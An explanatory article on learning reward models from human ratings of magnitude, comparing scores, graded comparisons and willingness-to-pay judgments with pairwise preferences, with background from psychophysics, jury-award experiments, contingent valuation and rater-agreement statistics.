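# Learning rewards from human ratings of magnitude

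## What scale feedback is and what a reward function needs from it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to maximise the total it receives from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, action or output. A programmer can write this rule for an arcade game, since the game already keeps score. Nobody has a comparable rule for a well-served drink or a helpful answer, so engineers often fit the reward function to human judgments. Most of this work asks people only which of two behaviours is better. Scale feedback is any judgment of how good a behaviour is, or how much better it is than another, given as a score, a slider position, a graded preference or a sum of money.

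*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot that brings a customer a drink. The customer may want milk, orange juice or water, and may also care whether the robot goes around the stove or carries the drink over it, where the drink could warm up and the robot could hit the handle of a pan. A trajectory is one such movement, recorded from start to finish. Its reward is a weighted sum of features that an expert has chosen, such as collisions and distance to the goal, and the weights express how much this customer cares about each feature. The robot starts without the weights and has to infer them from what the customer tells it. The result is a reward model, which is a reward function fitted to human judgments. In this example the model is a handful of weights, but for a chatbot it is usually a large neural network that takes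 a question and an answer and outputs a number.

Many systems give a reward at every step instead of one for the whole movement. The return is then the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. A policy is the machine's rule for picking an action in each situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities, and this averaging is one reason the sizes of rewards matter.

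### What one comparison tells the learner

Suppose the customer watches trajectories A and B and picks one. People do not pick with perfect reliability, so the reward model has to predict a probability. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A chosen over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) is the total reward that the model gives to A. The chance that a person chooses A depends only on the difference between R(A) and the reward of the alternative. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%, after which larger leads add little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats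 the other. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

A choice between two options has two possible answers, so it yields at most one bit of information, as Wilde and colleagues point out. It yields the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the robot could already predict the answer with 90% confidence, the choice yields about half a bit on average. Adding an "about equal" button raises the maximum to 1.6 bits, and a slider with 21 positions raises it to 4.4 bits, though some of that information is lost if the person rates inconsistently.

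The frequency of choices carries some information about size. If a customer picks A 73 times in 100, this model implies that A has a lead of 1. But measuring that frequency takes many answers to the same question, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically hold a single comparison for each pair. They also prove that comparisons alone can leave the sizes undetermined.

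### Four ways of asking how much

The most familiar form of scale feedback is the absolute rating, a score for one behaviour shown by itself. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 and fit the reward model by squared error, so that its rewards along a trajectory add up to roughly the score. Their raters were computer programs that divided the range of true returns into ten bins of equal width and reported which bin each behaviour fell into. Human raters can't be relied on to be this consistent.

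In a graded comparison, a person sees two options and says which is better and by how much. Wilde and colleagues use a slider from −1 to 1. The middle means no preference, and each end means a strong preference for the option on that side.

In moment-by-moment scoring, a person rates the machine while it acts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), participants taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. At any time, they could drag the mouse up for approval or down for disapproval, sending a value between −1 and 1 while Sophie kept acting. The learning algorithm applied each score to the current state of the kitchen, regardless of what the participant meant to score.

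Scale feedback can also be given in dollars. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to have one chatbot answer replaced by a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. This measure, called willingness to pay, is standard in experimental economics, though here nobody actually paid. Each judgment has the structure of a graded comparison, with dollars as the unit. The reward model learns by squared error to make the difference between its rewards for the two answers match the stated amount.

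### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

All four forms produce numbers, but numbers can mean more or less. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement by the operations that make sense on them, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his table. An ordinal scale records order and nothing else. The hardness of minerals is the usual example: a higher number means a harder stone, and the gap between two numbers means nothing. On an interval scale equal steps stand for equal differences. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, as length and the Kelvin scale do, and there "twice as much" has a meaning. (Below all of these come nominal scales, such as the numbers on players' shirts, which only tell things apart.)

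Stevens's table allows the median on an ordinal scale but requires at least an interval scale for the mean. This is because replacing the numbers on an ordinal scale with others in the same order leaves the same case in the middle, but can change where the mean falls among the cases.

Ordinal information, then, is information about which option is better. Cardinal information is about the relative size of differences: this improvement is worth three of that one. Comparisons give the ordinal kind directly. What do ratings give? The table is cautious here, listing raw scores as ordinal and standard scores as interval with a question mark. Whitfill and Slocum are blunter. On a Likert scale, a short row of grades such as "very bad" to "very good", they argue that 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than 5 out of 5, whereas five dollars really are worth five times one dollar. (They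 assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else is on offer.)

A reward function needs the differences between scores to be in the right proportions, so on a five-point scale, the step from 1 to 2 should be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Ratings aren't guaranteed to meet this requirement, but it is weaker than requiring a score of 5 to mean five times as much as a score of 1. Judgments about pairs also have an advantage whether or not they are expressed in dollars, because a difference has a natural zero (no preference) even when the rewards themselves do not.

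### Why the sizes have to be right

If a robot only made single choices between outcomes it could foresee, its reward function would only need to rank them. When chance affects the outcome, the reward function also needs to represent how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose going around the stove is safe and the customer values the result at 8. Going over the stove is quicker, and a clean delivery that way is worth 10, but one time in four the robot hits the pan and the result is worth 0. The expected reward for going over the stove is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5, so the robot should go around.

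Multiplying every reward by three changes the expected rewards to 22.5 and 24, and the decision stays the same. But if only the reward for the quick, clean delivery rises, to 12, while the other two stay at 8 and 0, the decision changes. The three outcomes keep their order, and any choice between two of them would be the same as before, but the expected reward for going over the stove is now 9, so the robot takes the risk.

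In general, a chance p of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, beats a certain middle outcome exactly when

p > (middle − worst) / (best − worst)

In the example, the threshold is 0.8 before the stretch and 0.67 after it. The right-hand side is a ratio of two differences, so it stays the same if all three rewards are multiplied by the same number or have the same constant added to them. An interval scale is therefore enough to determine the ratio, but an ordinal scale is not. In tasks whose length can vary, adding a constant to the rewards can change which behavior is best.

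Whitfill and Slocum prove the corresponding result for language models. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all possible models the same way if and only if r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and a is a positive number. The added amount b can vary with the prompt, but a must be the same for every prompt. A rater who spreads scores widely on medical questions and narrowly on poems therefore tells the learner, perhaps unintentionally, that medicine matters more.

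The result concerns which policy is best, but the overall scale of the rewards can still affect training. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a constant spread before training on them. If training includes a fixed-strength penalty for straying from the original model, tripling the rewards makes the penalty relatively weaker.

When rewards add up over time, their sizes matter even if nothing is random. Two moments worth 3 each give a higher return than one worth 5 and one worth 0. If the 5 becomes a 7, the second pair gives the higher return, even though the moments still rank in the same order by reward.

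Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of a learner that has only comparisons. Actions of type A always look worth 1 to the evaluator. Actions of type B look worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, where the evaluator overlooks their value. The evaluator therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives A a lead of about 0.4. Yet the evaluator's average judgment is 4 for B and 1 for A, so averaging separate scores for each action would have put B well ahead. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that comparisons favour policies with a high median over policies with a high mean, as Stevens's table would lead one to expect. The example depends on the reward model being unable to tell the two sorts of B apart. If its input included the distinguishing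 detail, it could learn a separate reward for each.

### How comparisons became the standard

Early interactive systems used scores. Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, took numerical rewards and punishments from its users. It received 3,171 of them from 254 people between May and October 2000. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues list inconsistent and drifting rewards among their difficulties in *Cobot*. Knox and Stone (2008) fitted an explicit model to the trainer's scores in *TAMER*. Their Tetris program cleared about 66 lines in its third game, while the rival methods in their comparison, which had no human trainer, cleared five at most. Most of those rivals did far better after hundreds or thousands of games. Knox and Stone also warned that human reward changes over time, because trainers raise their standards as the program improves.

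Christiano and colleagues wanted to train deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots, which can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could sit through and score. So they collected occasional human judgments, fitted a reward model to them, and used the model's predictions as the reward for training. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, gathered in less than an hour.

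The main reason "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives for using comparisons is that people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially on the robot tasks. The paper reports this as experience, without figures. It also reports an experiment without people, in which the reward model learned from either perfect comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip, both supplied by a program. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and the paper suggests this is probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the rewards had been clipped to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

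The scores came from a program and were exact, so this is evidence about fitting numbers of very uneven size, not about whether human scores are any good. In the same passage, Christiano and colleagues note that clipping would not work for the robots, because the relative magnitude of the rewards is important to learning there. Later users of the method have tended to overlook this remark. Christiano and colleagues accepted that magnitudes mattered, but relied on the Bradley-Terry curve to supply them.

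Researchers continued to use scores. That same year, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended moment-by-moment scoring to deep networks. But comparisons became so common that by the time of *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), "reinforcement learning from human feedback" often meant learning only from pairwise preferences.

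### The case against scores, and practice in 2026

Whitfill and Slocum attribute the field's reluctance to three worries: noise, calibration and mental effort. Noise means that the same person may give the same behaviour a 6 today and an 8 tomorrow. Calibration means putting ratings on a common scale, so that equal numbers express equal judgments. People do not do this on their own. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators graded aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, and their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Collecting more ratings from the same person will average out noise but will not correct a habit of marking low.

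The worry about effort looks the weakest. Casper and colleagues state that scoring demands more thought than comparing, but *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) argues nearly the reverse. A rating may take one click, while a comparison requires a person to keep two texts or videos in mind. It is easier to rate a piece of climate denial as harmful than to say which of two decent explainers a site should recommend. In Whitfill and Slocum's study, people reported that naming a sum of money took 6 to 10% longer than making a plain comparison. This evidence is anecdotal, but it does not suggest a prohibitive burden.

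Reward modelling in 2026 still relies heavily on comparisons. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) treats pairwise annotation as the common setting, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests Bradley-Terry-trained reward models from RewardBench2, a public leaderboard. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) also uses a Bradley-Terry fit to rank speech systems for Indian languages, but lets listeners answer "both good" or "both bad". Those two answers differ in absolute quality, which the plain Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent.

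Ratings have remained in use elsewhere. Fageot and colleagues call them the default in most applications, from film scores between 1 and 10 to likes on social media, and say they are much more abundant than comparisons.

Several projects now use both ratings and comparisons, which can conflict. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), on reward models for robots, has to repair data in which the item that wins a comparison has the lower score on a scale of 1 to 5. Fageot and colleagues combine the two in one formula by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose position the model learns along with everything else. In their simulations, using both worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) uses a threshold similar to that imaginary item. Its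 model allows different amounts of noise for ratings and comparisons but assumes the same amounts for every evaluator, so it treats a rater's consistent severity as noise.

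## How people turn a judged size into a number

To rate something, a person first forms an impression of how good it is and then picks a number to express that impression. Psychologists studied how people choose these numbers long before anyone trained machines on ratings. They worked mostly with lights, tones and weights, because they could measure those with instruments and check people's numbers against the measurements.

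### The power law

S. S. Stevens, the psychologist who sorted scales into ordinal, interval and ratio, championed a method called magnitude estimation. A participant hears a series of tones and gives each a number in proportion to how loud it seems, so that a tone that seems twice as loud gets twice the number. RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* dates his general formula to 1957, after dozens of such experiments:

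rating = k × sizeⁿ

The constant k reflects the participant's choice of unit, since they could call the first tone 10 or 100. The exponent n depends on what people are judging. Stevens argued for a power function because, in the data, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. If doubling a light's intensity multiplies its reported brightness by 1.4, whether the light starts dim or bright, then quadrupling the intensity must multiply the reported brightness by 1.4 × 1.4. A power function is the only smooth curve that behaves this way.

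When the exponent n is 0.5, making a light 100 times as strong makes the number people give it only 10 times as large. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents* lists this exponent for a briefly flashed point of light. The exponent for the length of a line is 1, so the numbers people give are proportional to the length. The exponent for heaviness is 1.45, so doubling a weight makes it feel about 2.7 times as heavy.

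An exponent other than 1 would considerably affect what a robot learns from ratings. Suppose three deliveries are worth 0, 25 and 100 to a customer whose ratings follow the power law with n = 0.5 and k = 1. The customer rates them 0, 5 and 10. The order is right, but the ratings make the middle delivery look half as good as the best one, when it is really a quarter as good. Given a choice between the middle delivery and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst, the robot would gamble only if the chance of getting the best was above 50%, whereas the customer would want it to gamble at anything above 25%.

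Squaring the ratings would correct the distortion, but only someone who knew that the exponent was 0.5 would know to do this. When people rate the brightness of lights, the experimenter can find the exponent by measuring the light and comparing the measurements with the ratings. The same method doesn't work for ratings of how good a delivery is, because no instrument measures that.

Even for lights and tones, the exponent can differ by a factor of two between individuals under identical conditions. It is also larger when people adjust a tone to match a given number than when they choose a number to match a given tone. *What are we estimating* (2016) adds that power laws seem to fit data pooled over many people better than data from individuals. The law may therefore be a poor guide to any particular rater, which is a problem if a reward model learns from only one rater.

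### Ratings depend on what else the rater has seen

Magnitude estimation lets people use any positive number. Most rating forms offer a fixed row of grades instead, and people have to decide how to spread what they see across it. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, describes the rating as a compromise between two quantities. One is the item's position in the range, meaning how far it lies between the smallest and the largest item in the set. The other is the share of the items that it outranks. On a scale from 0 to 10, with equal weights, the rule is

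rating = 10 × (0.5 × position in the range + 0.5 × share outranked)

An item exactly halfway up the range can get different scores even when its size and the extremes stay the same. If most of the other items are small and it outranks 80% of them, it scores 10 × (0.25 + 0.4) = 6.5. If most of the others are large and it outranks only 20%, it scores 10 × (0.25 + 0.1) = 3.5.

Within one set, a larger item always gets the higher rating, because both quantities rise with size. The gaps between ratings are a less reliable measure of the differences in size. If two items differ by only 2% of the range but 30% of the other items fall between them, the rule puts their ratings about 1.6 points apart. Two items that differ by 30% of the range, with nothing in between, get ratings about 1.5 points apart. A learner that assumed rating gaps were proportional to size differences would treat these two differences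 as roughly equal, though one is fifteen times as large as the other.

*How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* cites earlier research in which the surrounding set changed people's judgments of the length of lines, the size of bodies, the price of products and the quality of experiences. The paper's own results are about memory. A different model predicted the distortions there, one in which recalled values depend on how densely the set's items are packed within its range.

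A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, gives some evidence that context changes people's impressions, not only the labels they use. In two experiments, changing how often blue items appeared shifted how people sorted colours into categories. Range-frequency theory could predict the size of the shift, but so could a rival theory. In a further task, people judged only how similar the colours looked, with no categories named, and these judgments also changed when 90% of the items came from one category. If context changes impressions, relabelling the grades will not fully correct the ratings.

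The examples a rater sees therefore affect the scores used to train a reward model. Two raters who agree on how good a behaviour is can still score it differently if one has watched mostly failures and the other mostly successes. A single rater's scores can also drift as the learner improves.

### Outrage on a scale of six, and in dollars

An open-ended scale would at least spare people from fitting everything between two end marks. Money looks especially attractive as a scale because everyone uses it and it has a true zero. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) tested how well people handle such a scale when they set punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. The experiment was funded by Exxon, which had an obvious interest in the subject. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman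 and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for lawyers.

The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten short accounts of an injured customer suing a company. The accounts came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and, in four of the stories, the severity of the injury. Every version set the compensation at $200,000. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount in dollars.

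To estimate how much a verdict would depend on who was on the jury, the researchers simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each version and taking the median as the verdict. They then drew new juries for all 28 versions and correlated the two sets of verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets lined up perfectly, and 0 would mean that one set didn't help predict the other. They also checked how well each kind of jury predicted the median dollar award of everyone in the dollar group.

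| What the jury judged | Agreement between juries of 12 | Agreement between juries of 30 | Agreement of juries of 12 with the overall median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that juries that never mentioned money predicted the community's dollar award slightly better than juries that set awards themselves. In one case against a large company, the typical simulated jury awarded $2 million, with a 95% range of $500,000 to $15 million. But men and women, rich and poor, and white, black and Hispanic respondents ranked the cases in almost the same order of deserved punishment.

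Sunstein and colleagues attribute the erratic awards to what psychologists call scaling without a modulus. A modulus is a reference item with an agreed number. For example, an experimenter might play a tone and tell everyone to call it 10. Jurors get no such reference. One may think of $100,000 as a severe penalty and another may start at $5 million, and both can then scale their awards sensibly from case to case. Their awards could differ fiftyfold even if they agree on the ratios between cases. Sunstein later wrote that people lack a clear sense of what the different points on the dollar scale mean. Someone who prices many chatbot answers in succession, as Whitfill and Slocum's raters did, may settle on a consistent unit, but different people may settle on different units.

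The experiment makes the bounded scales look slightly better than they are. A scale from 0 to 6 has no room for a fiftyfold disagreement, so some of the agreement comes from the scale's limits. The cases also ranged from trivial to appalling, with average punishment ratings between about 0.5 and 5.1, and people agree more easily on such a set than on cases of similar gravity. Taking the median of 12 people's judgments hides much of the disagreement between individuals, which Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge was considerable. Part of the difference between ratings and dollar awards is also informative. Awards rose with the size of the company, presumably because a fine that would ruin a small firm would have little effect on a large one.

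Taking logarithms would reduce the spread of the dollar amounts, since it turns every tenfold difference into the same step. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues had found that the logarithms of real jury awards were fairly predictable. Sunstein and colleagues accepted this, but replied that defendants pay in dollars, not log dollars. A similar objection applies to reward functions. A model fitted to log dollars would have steadier targets, but it would treat an increase from $1 to $10 as equal to one from $10 to $100, and the machine would pursue that objective.

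Discussion among jurors does not seem to make awards more consistent. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a later book of mock-jury experiments by Sunstein and others, reports that awards were larger and more variable when people deliberated.

Bounded ratings also had a weakness in the Texas experiment. Everyone judged the first case before seeing any of the others, and people tended to rate it towards the middle of the scale. This effect was much smaller than the problem with dollars, but it arose in the same situation as an absolute rating, where a person judges one item without others to compare it with.

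### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The juries' awards varied too much from person to person, whereas critics of willingness-to-pay surveys complain that the average answer varies too little with what people are asked to pay for. Economists use these surveys, a method called contingent valuation, to put a price on things that aren't sold in markets. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon expected a damage claim based on such a survey and hired a research group to test the method.

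Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers the most their household would agree to pay each year for wire nets to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Households would pay through higher prices, as oil companies passed on the cost of the nets. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

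Under the power law, a rise in payment from $80 to $88 for a hundredfold increase in birds implies an exponent of about 0.02. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass easily and later wrote that the result surprised him. That result led a US government panel in 1993 to require evidence that the answers in any such survey vary with the size of the damage, a requirement now known as the scope test.

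The economist Richard Carson gave the main reply in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He grants that badly made surveys produce insensitivity, but argues that people are capable of better. The bird survey was a quick questionnaire in shopping malls. It also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a shopper who went by the percentages saw three small quantities. When Carson trimmed the extreme answers, payments rose by about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of birds saved. He still concedes that the study is probably evidence of insensitivity, if one accepts a mall survey as evidence.

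Carson makes a stronger case with a repeat of the bird survey by David Schkade and John Payne, who asked 87 people to think aloud as they answered. The average answers were $84, $62 and $122, so they did not rise steadily with the number of birds. Without the two largest answers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88, which do rise. Carson also lists about 30 studies in which separate groups paid significantly more for the larger good.

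Passing the scope test is good evidence that people do not ignore size altogether, but it is weaker evidence that they get the sizes right. Carson says the test has no bearing on how large the difference should be. A rise from $54 to $88 passes, even though it corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.1. The test is therefore not enough for learning a reward function, which requires cardinal information as well as the ordinal information the test checks.

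In *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, Burrows asks whether payments respond adequately to scope. Of 111 studies of environmental goods that people value largely without using them, 54% failed the scope test. Only 21 made it possible to calculate the exponent, which economists call the scope elasticity. It was below 0.2 in 12 of those studies and above 0.5 in 3.

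A low exponent need not be a mistake, because people may care less about each additional bird. They may also doubt that a very large programme would work. *Diagnosing insensitivity to scope in contingent valuation* (2020) found that sensitivity improved after allowing for such doubts and for diminishing value, and concluded that a failed scope test is not enough to invalidate a study. But if the right exponent is unknown, flat answers could come from people who value 200,000 birds only slightly more than 2,000, or from people who never considered the number.

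Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that the dollar amounts survey respondents say they would pay, and those jurors award, express attitudes such as sympathy for drowning birds or outrage at a company. Sympathy does not grow a hundredfold when there are a hundred times as many birds, and there is no agreed rate for converting it into dollars.

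People do much better when they can see several amounts at once. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, the same respondents valued three successive rises in the water level. They put a high value on the first, a higher one on the second and much less on the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's tufa towers. Kahneman objected that such tests merely prompt people to be consistent, but simple consistency would have made them pay more for every rise. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, wrote in the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues that surveys showing each person a single amount demand more of people than markets do, since shoppers can compare what is on the shelf. Raters see at least two items when they make a graded comparison, but may see only one when they give an absolute rating.

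### Are the steps of a scale equal?

A consistent rater who takes full account of size may still use a scale with unequal steps. Suppose one policy earns ratings of 3 and 3 on two deliveries, and another earns 1 and 5. Both average 3. If each grade stands for its square, the averages are 9 and 13, and the uneven policy is better. If each grade stands for its square root, the averages are 1.73 and 1.62, and the steady policy is better. Squares and square roots both keep the five grades in order, so we can't determine from the order alone which reading is right.

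*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) criticizes surveys in which people call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", because each answer covers a range of possible happiness and the survey does not record where in that range a person falls. Researchers often assume that happiness within each group they compare follows a bell curve, and estimate the curve's mean and spread from the share of people who give each answer.

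Suppose this gives group A a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A seems happier on average. If we replace every person's happiness h with eʰ and move the boundaries between the answers in the same way, everyone still gives the same answer. But the average of eʰ over a bell curve is exp(mean + variance / 2), which is 4.5 for A and 6.9 for B, so B is now happier on average. Bond and Lang show that some such transformation can reverse the ranking whenever the two spreads differ.

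Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. They found that none of the nine could be established without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. The problem remains even if everyone uses the answer options in the same way, so putting raters on a common scale would not remove it.

Economists have held this doubt since the 1930s, according to a Happier Lives Institute paper on the comparability of subjective scales, which treats Bond and Lang as a prominent recent example. Statisticians have long disputed the idea that the type of scale should dictate the analysis. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that users of Stevens's categories ignore both the original criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis.

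Comparing medians would avoid the problem, but a learner that maximises expected return needs averages. A more promising response is to ask how unequal the steps would have to be to reverse a ranking. Ratings of 2 and 5 have a higher mean than ratings of 3 and 3, and the ranking reverses only if the step from 2 to 3 is larger than the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 combined. If no step on the scale is more than twice as large as any other, this reversal cannot happen. Bond and Lang's reversals are always possible in principle, but a modest limit on how uneven the steps are rules out many of them. Close calls, such as 3 and 3 against 1 and 5, remain undecided under any limit short of exact equality.

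The jury experiment offers a rough check on whether real scales stay within such a limit. Among the cases against large companies, one with an average punishment rating of 3.27 drew a median award of $300,000, one rated 4.82 drew $1 million, and one rated 5.14 drew $2 million. A point near the top of the scale therefore corresponded to about seven times as many dollars as a point in the middle. But the awards were too erratic for this ratio to be reliable. Another case, rated 4.95, drew only $560,000.

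## How consistent ratings are when measured

A rating scale is of little use if people can't repeat their own ratings, even if its steps are equal. Researchers measure a rater's self-agreement by showing them the same item twice and checking how often the two ratings match. They can also measure agreement between raters by giving the same item to several people. A rater who always marks two points lower than everyone else may have high self-agreement but never match the other raters.

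### Correcting for luck

A percentage of matching ratings looks easy to interpret, but some matches happen by luck. If two people each call 90% of answers wrong, and choose which ones at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two sets of ratings, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

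Kappa is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If they would agree on 82% of the answers by chance and actually agreed on 91%, kappa would be 0.5.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a near miss as better than a wide one. It is based on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

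For scores, the disagreement between two ratings is usually the square of their difference. The expected disagreement is the average over all possible pairs of ratings, regardless of which item each belongs to. (An ordinal version, for scales whose steps may be unequal, uses a distance based on how many ratings lie between the two.)

Suppose two people score four clips, and their pairs of scores are 1 and 2, 2 and 2, 4 and 5, and 5 and 5. The average squared difference within a clip is 0.5. Across all pairs of the eight scores it is 5.57, so alpha is 0.91. Now suppose the clips are all about equally good, and the scores are 3 and 4, 4 and 4, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4. The average squared difference within a clip is still 0.5, but across all pairs it is only 0.43. Alpha falls to −0.17 because the clips hardly differ, even though the two people's scores are as close as before.

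This happened with real data in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), where four people rated chatbots' responses day by day. Alpha was 0.84 for one chatbot and below zero for four others whose behaviour hardly changed, although the raters agreed most on those four. Alpha therefore describes how well a group of raters can tell a particular set of items apart, and it can change when the items change.

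High agreement percentages often fall once corrected for chance. Physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed 84.1% of the time on whether an AI's answer was correct, with an alpha of 0.598. Scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a reviewer's criticism of a paper was correct, but their kappa was only 0.28. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.82 for the same judgments. These measures can differ widely when nearly every item belongs in one category, so it helps to see the raw percentage as well.

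### A hundred robot clips, judged twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested whether scores are less repeatable than a choice between "good" and "bad". They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge a robot arm that was trying to press a button. The arm's six attempts, three successful and three failed, were shown as 100 three-second clips of one movement each. Half the participants clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10.

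After the hundredth clip, the same hundred clips played again unannounced. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition. The researchers chose an easy task so that confusion about the robot's goal would not add to the inconsistency in the ratings.

On average, participants using the two buttons repeated 76.3% of their judgments. Those giving scores repeated only 25.2% exactly, but 58.2% of their second scores were within one point of the first and 77.7% were within two. The whole study took almost the same time with either method, averaging 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores and 29 minutes 22 seconds with buttons.

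Some of the inconsistency was drift. Between the two viewings, 41 of the 45 scorers changed their average by more than half a point, and 33 of the 45 button users changed their share of "good" by more than five percentage points. Just over half of each group became more generous. The shift was statistically significant for 27 scorers and 15 button users, after correcting for the number of people tested. The difference between the groups is partly due to the format, because a small change of mood can change a score without turning a "bad" into a "good".

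The participants also differed from each other. A typical scorer's ratings differed significantly from those of 84.4% of the other scorers, compared with 58.1% for button users. The test compares how often people gave high and low ratings, regardless of which clips received them. Two people who put all hundred clips in the same order would count as different if one gave consistently lower ratings. The result is therefore strong evidence of poor calibration, but weak evidence of whether people disagreed over which movements were better.

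The extra variation may not have made scores less useful for learning. Different learning methods treat human feedback as an estimate of different quantities, such as how much better an action is than the robot's usual behaviour in that situation. Yu and colleagues calculated three of these quantities and correlated each with the feedback. They found no significant difference between scores and buttons on any of the three (p = 0.97, 0.75 and 0.81). This does not prove that the two formats are equally good. The correlation also depends only on order, so it does not show whether the sizes of the scores were right. To make the scores more useful, Yu and colleagues built STEADY, a filter that rescales them before learning.

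### What a two-point tolerance hides

Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap in self-agreement vanishes if small mismatches are allowed, since 77.7% is about the same as 76.3%. But allowing mismatches also makes lucky matches more common. How much more common depends on which scores a person uses:

| | Exact match | Within one point | Within two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the experiment | 25.2% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
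| Random choice among all scores from 0 to 10 | 9.1% | 25.6% | 40.5% |
| Random choice among scores from 5 to 9 | 20% | 52% | 76% |

Someone who ignored the robot and used only five neighbouring scores could be almost as consistent as the real participants. Button clicks can also agree by chance. Random clicking gives 50% agreement if half the clicks are "good" and 68% if four-fifths are.

If people used every option in each format equally often, a kappa-style correction for chance would give 0.63 for scores within two points and 0.53 for buttons, making scores the more consistent format. If they used only scores from 5 to 9, the corrected figure for scores would be 0.07. The paper reports that most participants gave a balanced mix of high and low feedback, but this does not show that they used the whole scale evenly, because someone who uses only 3 to 7 also has a balanced average. The paper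 gives no chance-corrected figures, so the similar percentages do not show whether scores and buttons are equally reliable or which is better.

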